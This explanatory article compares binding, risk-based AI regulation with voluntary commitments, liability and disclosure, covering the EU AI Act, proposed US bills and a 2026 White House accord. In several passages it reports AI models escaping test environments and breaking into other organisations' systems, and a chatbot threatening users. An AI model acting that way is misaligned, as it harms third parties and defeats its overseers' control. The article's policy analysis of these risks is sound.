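# Binding, risk-based regulation for AI safety, and the limits set by proportionality and democratic values

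## What binding, directly enforceable and risk-based regulation means

Governments, companies and standards bodies try to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in many ways, from ethical guidelines to criminal law. One position is that the law should bind AI developers, that a public authority should enforce it against them directly, and that their duties should increase with the risk. The European Union has gone furthest in putting this into practice. Its AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, when, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, other regulators were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Most opponents of this position want some rules, but they would rather rely on company promises, lawsuits after harm occurs, or only a duty to publish information. They doubt that a legislature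 can measure the risk or that a regulator can keep up with it.

### Hard law, soft law and what lies between

Hard law, or a binding rule, is a legal duty whose breach a public authority or court can punish or correct. Soft law is anything that guides conduct without that backing. Marchant, in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as instruments that set "substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government". In practice, hard and soft law are two ends of a scale.

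| Instrument | Who writes it | An AI example | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave | Criticism; the company may also rewrite the policy |
| Public commitment | Companies, often with a government as host | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 | Loss of reputation |
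| Code of practice | Experts and officials, with industry taking part | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | The company has to show in some other way that it obeys the AI Act |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its use of AI | Loss of a certificate |
| Statute | A legislature | The EU AI Act | Fines and orders |
| Licence | An authority, under a statute | China's security assessment and filing for public generative AI services | The service may not launch |

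Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, counted 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. Public bodies created 36% of the programmes, so soft law is not only industry self-regulation. Its advantages are that any organisation can write a programme, revise it quickly and apply it across borders. But only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. The count stops in 2019, so it excludes companies' promises about today's most capable models.

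Instruments also move along the scale from soft to hard law. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. Statutes rely on softer texts too. Kaminski (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a "softer belly of technical standards". For example, the Act requires a system to be accurate and robust, and engineers in a standards committee work out what that means. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and cites the delay in standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected.

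A voluntary promise can gain legal force. Two companies can write it into a contract, and consumer law in many countries punishes firms that mislead customers about what they do. The court then enforces the contract or the consumer law, because the promise alone is not legally binding.

### Three things that "directly" can mean

European lawyers use "direct" for several properties of a rule, and a rule can have one without the others.

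*Direct applicability* means that an EU law applies in member states without their parliaments having to pass it. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012), a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", whereas a directive binds each state only as to the result and leaves the form and methods to national authorities. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the example of the directive on working time, which sets mandatory rest periods and a limit on weekly hours that each country applies through its own law. The AI Act is a regulation, so developers in Lisbon and Tallinn face the same text.

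*Direct effect* means that a person or company can rely on a rule of EU law before a national court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *50 years of direct effect of EU law benefitting citizens and companies* (2013) recounts the customs dispute that gave rise to the doctrine in 1963. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport firm importing goods from Germany, objected that the Netherlands was charging a higher duty than the treaty allowed. The Dutch tax authority replied that the treaty created obligations only towards other member states, so a private firm could not invoke it. The Court sided with the firm, holding that EU law gives individuals rights that national courts must protect. The rule at issue was in a treaty rather than a regulation, which is a good reason to distinguish direct effect from direct applicability.

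Few AI Act duties can be used this way, because most are duties companies owe to authorities, such as keeping documentation or reporting incidents. Article 86 is an exception. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, and the first two cases to invoke the Act before the EU's top court both concern it. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, judged that neither could succeed on that basis yet. Someone who wants damages from a company must also meet the conditions of national law. In Germany, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, the claimant must show that the provision is at least partly meant to protect individuals against the violation of a specific legal interest.

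*Direct enforcement* means that an authority can apply the rule, as it stands, to a company. In debates on AI safety, "directly enforceable" nearly always has this meaning. Enforcement can begin well after a rule becomes binding and directly applicable. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. During that year, the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, and that the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for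 information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Anyone may also report a suspected breach to the office, but a complainant has less control over what happens next than a claimant in court.

### Before harm and after it

Rules can also be *ex ante*, imposing duties before any harm occurs, or *ex post*, attaching consequences to harm afterward. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) uses this distinction to contrast the AI Act's preventive duties with liability law. For example, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) and register it in an EU database before selling it. A provider that skips the assessment breaks the law even if the system never harms anyone.

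A liability claim starts with a victim, who typically has to prove the damage, a fault or defect, and a causal link between them. The causal link is hard to prove when the cause lies inside a system that even its makers understand poorly. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to ease that burden, then withdrew it in 2025. Claims therefore rest largely on national law, though EU law still has some influence. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites the judgment in *Sanofi Pasteur*, under which national courts might sometimes have to accept a factual presumption, an inference that judges draw when direct evidence is unavailable.

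When a rule is enforced and who enforces it are separate questions. Public authorities also act after the event, most clearly through a recall. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Liability also has some preventive effect, since a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care, but this incentive extends only to roughly the amount the company is able to pay.

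### Two senses of "risk-based"

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It leaves open how to combine them, which can affect how systems rank. Suppose one system has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and another is certain to kill ten. Multiplying probability by severity gives ten expected deaths for each. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) think the Act implies a "severity-first" method, which would presumably rank the first system as the graver risk.

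In discussions of the AI Act, "risk-based" usually means that the *legislator* sorts AI into classes and gives each class different duties. The Act bans some uses, imposes requirements on others and leaves most alone. Gasiola and colleagues describe this as top-down sorting, in which the legislator and the Commission assess the risk in the abstract and set the classes, and companies then work out where their products fall.

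The other sense is older and concerns the *regulator*. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) starts from the fact that regulators cannot enforce every rule in every firm all the time. A risk-based regulator makes the resulting choices openly. It sets its objectives and decides how much failure it will tolerate. It then scores each firm on the dangers inherent in the business and on how well management controls them, and sends its inspectors where the scores are worst. Britain's financial regulator at the time had fifteen grades of risk. Black and Baldwin were writing just after the banking crisis of 2007–9, when many people believed that this method had failed the British public. They defended a more flexible version and insisted that such scoring is never neutral, because somebody has to decide what level of failure is acceptable.

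The two senses have different consequences for a company. A developer whose product falls into a statute's lowest class has no duties under that statute, while one that the regulator scores as low-risk still has every duty but is inspected less often. If a legislature puts a product in the wrong class, it may have to amend the law, whereas a regulator that misjudges a risk can send its inspectors elsewhere next month, with less public debate. The two methods combine easily, and an authority that enforces a tiered law with a small staff can hardly avoid using both.

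Both differ from "risk regulation", which means any law that targets a risk, even if it puts the same duties on everyone.

### General-purpose models, systemic risk and the harms of AI safety

The AI Act began as a law about products with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. Its drafters later added rules for the *general-purpose AI model*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many different products. The model is the trained network, and a chatbot is one system built on it. As a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a recital of the Act that mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which is a low threshold by current standards.

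Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, security, rights or society as a whole. "Most advanced" means most advanced at the time, so the standard changes as models improve. The European Commission notes that some less advanced models can also qualify, for example because very many people use them.

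Discussions of AI safety usually concern a narrower group of harms. One is misuse, in which somebody uses a model to develop a biological or chemical weapon or to mount a cyberattack. Another is loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. 高 reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform outside their test environment. The third is large accidents, such as the failure of an AI system that a power grid depends on.

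Harms to individual rights differ from safety catastrophes, although the same statutes often cover both. Article 1 of the EU's AI Act lists health, safety and fundamental rights together, along with democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and the Commission's examples of systemic risk include large-scale discrimination and disinformation as well as weapons and loss of control. A rights harm typically falls on an identifiable person, such as an applicant rejected by biased software or an employee whose emotions are being read by a camera, and the legal question is whether the interference was justified. A safety catastrophe would harm many people who had never dealt with the developer, and the question beforehand is how likely it is and how severe it would be.

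Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, see this mixture as a change in European law. Rules on food or pollution started from scientific evidence about hazards, whereas EU digital law measures risk largely against constitutional values. The worst AI safety harms do not necessarily suit risk-based law better than rights harms do, although deaths can be counted and dignity can't be. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, and Black and Baldwin had already warned that rare events do not support reliable calculation. The difference between safety and rights harms still affects what counts as evidence. For example, experience with the Act's rules on hiring software is weak evidence about whether law can prevent a model from helping to make a weapon.

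### Binding law in December 2026

In the EU, the AI Act's bans, its duties for general-purpose models and most of its transparency rules applied by December 2026. A new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Digital Omnibus had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

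The United States had binding AI safety law mainly at state level. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has since January 2026 required large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York enacted a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, but federal law did cover particular harms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images, and general consumer law applies to AI companies as it does to any other company.

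South Korea belongs on the list. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is binding and risk-based, with added duties for "high-impact" uses and for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Enforcement is mild so far. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. China belongs there too. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required services offered to the public that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state, which in practice works much like a licence. The rules are binding and the state enforces them directly, but a good part of what they control is political content.

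## The case for binding rules enforced by a public regulator

On 16 September 2026, when the US had no federal statute on frontier AI, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate to ask for one. The signatories included consumer and civic groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, and AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a signatory, published, they urged Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards for developers. They also asked for compulsory, independent audits of advanced models and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

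The signatories pointed to that summer's incidents with AI agents and to several whistleblowers' accounts. They granted that companies had made progress with voluntary agreements, but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also asserted that companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust, but did not count kept and broken promises. Compliance studies are a better source for that. Much of the case for binding rules would hold even if every developer meant well.

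### Harm to people who had no say

"No industry gets to police itself," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, when she and two colleagues announced a federal bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She complained of AI models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. A company hacked this way may never have dealt with the developer. It had no say in how carefully the model was tested, and it can't protect itself by switching suppliers. Hugging Face was in this position when OpenAI's models broke into its platform.

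Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and it can distort a developer's decisions about testing. Suppose a round of tests costs $20 million and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The tests prevent $100 million of expected harm, five times what they cost. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than $10 billion, so the tests save the developer only $10 million in expected losses, and it is better off skipping them.

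Lawsuits have the same limit, whereas a legal duty to test costs a small firm as much as a rich one. The weak point is the one-in-a-thousand figure, because a legislature that guesses too high will require tests that cost more than they are worth.

### Competition punishes the careful firm

A developer that cares about outsiders still has to stay in business. Testing takes time, so a rival that skips it can release first. The table shows this as a game between two firms, each deciding whether to test a new model thoroughly before release. The payoffs are invented. Higher numbers are better, and firm A's payoff comes first.

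| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **Firm A skips** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If firm B tests, firm A gets 8 by testing and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 3 by testing, because B takes most of the market, and 5 by skipping. Either way A gains 2 by skipping, and B faces the same payoffs. So both skip and get 5 each, although each would have got 8 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The firms could promise to test, but each would still gain 2 by breaking the promise.

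Now suppose a regulator fines any firm that skips. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the firm. Since skipping was worth an extra 2 in both cases, an expected penalty above 2 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches one offender in four, a quarter of the fine must exceed 2, so the fine must exceed 8. In general:

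*fine > gain from skipping ÷ probability of detection*

If the regulator catches only one offender in twenty, the fine has to exceed 40. A regulator with few inspectors therefore needs very large fines, which won't deter a firm that can't pay them.

Under an effective rule, both firms test, get 8 each and pay no fines, so both are better off than before. This may partly explain why developers have asked for regulation. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But a company that wants its rivals bound may still prefer a weak rule for itself. In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than a bill already before the House, and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous release.

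Some evidence points to the pressure the game describes. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, recalls that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced "A race starts today" when the company launched its AI search engine in February 2023. Shortly afterwards, its chatbot threatened users. The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that more testing would have caught the fault or that Microsoft missed it because of competition.

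The game leaves out several things that matter:

- **Reputation.** If customers desert a firm whose model misbehaves, and the loss is worth more than 2, the firm will test without any regulator.
- **Liability.** Expected damages work like an expected penalty, up to the limit of what the firm can pay.
- **Repeated dealings.** Firms that meet year after year can retaliate against one that cheats, which sometimes sustains cooperation.
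- **Foreign rivals.** If firm B is abroad and the fine can't reach it, A tests and B skips. A gets 3 and B gets 10, which is worse for A than if there had been no rule.

The game also assumes that tests find dangers and that the regulator can tell a real test from a token one. Foreign rivals are the hardest of these problems for supporters of national law, because a stricter penalty at home does not affect them. The argument from competition is strongest where one authority can regulate all the main competitors, or where a large market such as the EU can make following its rules a condition of entry.

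### What a legal duty can secure

A company is most likely to withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which may also be when the promise matters most. Ayobami found that the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then in force explicitly allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if another developer reached, or came close to, a dangerous level of capability without adequate protection. With this provision, Anthropic openly acknowledged the competitive pressure it faced. Ayobami concedes that the provision is understandable for a firm that expects to be undercut, but it leaves the decision to lower safeguards with a company that is itself competing.

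Governments write voluntary rules too. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for federal assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) notes that companies that decline face no enforceable penalty.

Legislatures also back away from their rules, but not as easily as a company, which can change its policy without outside approval. To postpone its rules on high-risk systems, the EU had to pass an amending law in public, and the original text remained binding until then.

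Disclosure is a separate problem, because developers hold most of the information that a regulator would need. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and limits, despite a commitment to report them publicly. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, an internal council reviewed whether the laboratory was following its own safety framework. Ayobami uses both cases to argue that outsiders can't verify a voluntary promise. Verification is even harder for models that a company uses internally and never releases. The signatories of the Senate letter accused companies of not being fully open about loss of control in such models.

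Ayobami would require by law reports before deployment, reports afterwards on how well the safeguards worked, and immediate notice of incidents. Developers of the most capable models might also have to notify the regulator before training begins. He accepts that companies would remain better than officials at evaluating their own models, so he adds audits by government-accredited outsiders. This part of the case persuades many people who oppose heavier regulation. It supports a law that compels disclosure, but justifying a law that sets how safe models must be requires a further argument.

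One argument for binding rules is that companies measure danger differently. According to Ayobami, Meta's framework required safeguards only once a model had every capability needed for a given threat, while OpenAI and Anthropic might act when it had only some of them. Two similar models could therefore get different treatment depending on who built them. He would copy the reform of American bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks designed the scenarios they used to test their own resilience. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve set common scenarios, from a baseline to a severe downturn, and the banks ran them through their own models.

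A common minimum standard also binds companies that have made no voluntary commitments. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, liked the suggestion that AI companies should host independent monitors, but in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) he insisted on legislation so that the requirement would cover all of them. Voluntary schemes tend to attract the firms that need them least. However, a mistake in a common standard affects every developer at once. The Federal Reserve could draw on a long record of recessions to write its stress-test scenarios for banks, but AI regulators have no comparable record.

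### Public decisions about public risk

The last argument is about authority, and it applies even to a careful, honest and well-informed developer. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but expertise in machine learning does not give them the right to decide for everyone else whether better medicines or higher productivity justify that risk. Jacobs wanted a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise".

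Any law on catastrophic risk requires someone to judge how much risk is acceptable. One American bill, the FRONTIER Act, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition does not specify how to weigh benefits against deaths. Somebody has to decide that, and on this argument it should be an authority that voters can remove or a court can overrule.

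Public authority is better than private authority only if people can see how officials use it. By October 2026 the Trump administration was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Such a system lets public officials decide but gives citizens little means of checking their decisions. Supporters of binding rules can reasonably reply that Congress should write the powers and their limits into a statute.

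### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the original version in July, and Trahan later revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The details here are from the July text, as summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks and notify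 the government of critical safety incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation, which is a private assessor licensed by the government, and give it access to their unredacted records at any time.

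If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes the July bill as "a visibility bill at heart" with an emergency power attached. That description still fits the revised bill, since Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards in it.

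The SAFE AI Act goes further. Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, though the Secretary of Commerce would get the power to halt a model almost at once.

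Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, promising oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development" in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The act is the only one of the three with a full licensing system.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compels | Safety frameworks, audits, reports on models and incidents | Safety frameworks, incident reports, compliance with government safety standards | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
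| Who examines the models or the company | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | Secretary of Commerce, by temporary emergency order | Secretary of Commerce, before release or in an emergency | The government, by withholding approval |
| Sanctions | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order; prosecution if wilful (July text) | Civil penalties; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Without approval, the developer may not release the model |

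Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation that lasted a year would cost a company at most $365 million in fines. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected penalty is about $91 million. By the deterrence condition, that would deter a company only if it gained less than $91 million by breaking the rule. For a company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years, being first to release a new model could easily be worth more. The yearly audits and the permanent assessor raise the chance of detection. If that chance reached nine in ten, the expected penalty would be about $329 million.

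The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promised civil penalties in their announcement but gave no amounts. The draft's liability rule adds a further cost that increases with the harm.

### Why only some supporters want licensing

All three bills would let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ in what the company may do before the government decides. A licensing law bars release until an authority approves the model, while the FRONTIER Act lets the company go ahead until an authority uses its emergency power to intervene. If officials are slow, safe models are delayed under licensing, and dangerous ones can be released under the FRONTIER Act.

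People who fear irreversible harm would rather accept the delays of licensing, because no fine can undo a catastrophe. Maloy, who co-sponsors the SAFE AI Act, thinks companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Releasing a model to the public without a licence is also easy to detect, because a company can hardly do it in secret. In the testing game, a regulator that catches every offender needs a fine of just over 2 instead of 8. Licensing loses this advantage for models that a company keeps for its own use, unless the licence also covers internal deployment.

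Some supporters see licensing as a later step. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a federal evaluation programme in 2025. According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), developers would have to submit information to the Department of Energy and could not deploy advanced systems until they met the programme's requirements. Within 360 days, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. Its *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the bill for taking the possibility of superintelligence seriously. Those who share MIRI's fear may find even a licence too permissive. Barrett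 (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on a September 2026 bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

Supporters of binding rules who stop short of licensing doubt that regulators could run it well. An official who has to approve or refuse a model needs a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones. When OpenAI proposed a federal framework in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the framework's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. Without such methods, officials could end up approving models as a formality or refusing them arbitrarily. An emergency order also requires evidence, but only about the few models that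 have already given cause for alarm.

A licensing office would also need a large expert staff. The July version of the FRONTIER Act assigned its rule-making to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill created this post in a single line of its definitions. If a small office had to approve every advanced model, its backlog could delay the whole industry. Requiring approval before release also raises a free-speech objection, which applies less strongly to a duty to report incidents.

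A binding law also has to pass Congress. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Solender (2026) notes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, backed the July FRONTIER Act because it covered "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A legislator who would prefer licensing might still vote for audits and an emergency power if only those could pass this year.

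## The case for lighter means: voluntary commitments, liability and mandatory disclosure

On 29 September 2026, thirteen days after advocates asked the Senate for binding standards, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI. That day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

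Some opponents of binding safety standards want no new AI statute, at least for now, because they think company commitments and ordinary lawsuits work better. Others want a statute that requires developers to publish their safety measures and report accidents, but leaves rules about the measures themselves for later. The accord fits the first position, and laws passed in California, New York and Illinois fit the second.

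### What the six companies promised

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that a company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking into other systems.
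2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The line about hacking was a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

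The agreement is almost certainly the one some sources call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses that name for a document with the same six signatories and four points, from the same White House meeting.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted the five deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The fifth deadline is weaker, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for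 external auditor* says only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January. The auditors also have no date by which they must finish, as Stan points out, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

Under the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", a company that misses every deadline faces no penalty. Asked about misuse of AI, he said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and could most easily treat a broken public promise as a legal wrong.

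Some auditors are themselves worried about the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules for auditors would protect both the public and careful auditors, who now face cheaper, careless competitors. Both writers work for firms that would profit from such rules. Their concern is still reasonable, because each developer chooses and pays its own auditor and can meet the December deadline with a lenient one.

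The accord has won qualified praise from supporters of light regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The people involved disagree about what should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The accord's text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

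### Why leave safety to companies and courts

The first argument for lighter means is that the engineers who train a model see its failures before anyone else, while regulators learn of them second-hand. A legislature that orders a particular test may pick one that measures the wrong thing, or one that nobody yet knows how to run. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, adds that the safeguards are as immature as the science of the risks. On this view, companies should try out a practice voluntarily before it becomes compulsory. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and these later became the basis of federal rules.

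A company can also rewrite its safety policy in weeks. Critics complain that this lets it weaken the policy, but it can tighten the policy just as quickly. If a model escapes from a test environment on Monday, the developer can change all its test environments by Friday without waiting for a legislature.

Mistakes in a statute last longer. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years, and lawsuits have added to the delay. The process has held up clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment. Nobody planned this when the law was written, and it has proved hard to undo.

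Rules can also favour large firms, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. If a law costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. The large company may even welcome the law. The argument is weaker against laws that exempt smaller firms, as the California and New York laws do for their heaviest duties.

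Supporters of this position also argue that existing laws already apply to AI. Before the 2024 presidential primary in New Hampshire, a political consultant used an AI clone of President Biden's voice in phone calls that discouraged people from voting. The Federal Communications Commission applied a 1991 law on automated calls. Wildeford reports a $6 million fine for the consultant and $1 million for the company that transmitted the calls. Neither fine was against the maker of the voice-cloning software. The case shows that old laws can be used against people who misuse AI, but it is weak evidence that they can be used against developers. To argue that developers are covered too, supporters rely mainly on the law of negligence.

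### How a pledge can become a standard of care

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures somebody. To win damages in an American court, the victim generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person or company would have in its position, and that this failure caused the harm. Courts can work out what counts as reasonable care case by case, without a statute. They do so partly by looking at what others in the same business do, so voluntary commitments can help shape the legal standard.

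Take the accord's promise of outside audits, and suppose that a developer's model later breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down.

1. **Pledge.** Several leading developers promise that outsiders will audit their controls.
2. **Practice.** Most of them do it. Other developers follow, and specialists come to regard an audit as a sensible precaution. The practice has to be common, but it need not be universal.
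3. **Departure.** One developer skips the audit to save time, and its model attacks the hospital.
4. **Lawsuit.** The hospital sues for negligence. Its lawyers show the court the pledge and the rivals' audits, and call experts to testify that a careful developer would have had one too.
5. **Judgment.** The judge or jury decides whether skipping the audit was unreasonable. The hospital must also show that an audit would probably have prevented the attack.
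6. **Aftermath.** If the hospital wins, other developers learn that skipping an audit can cost them a great deal of money, and their insurers learn it as well.

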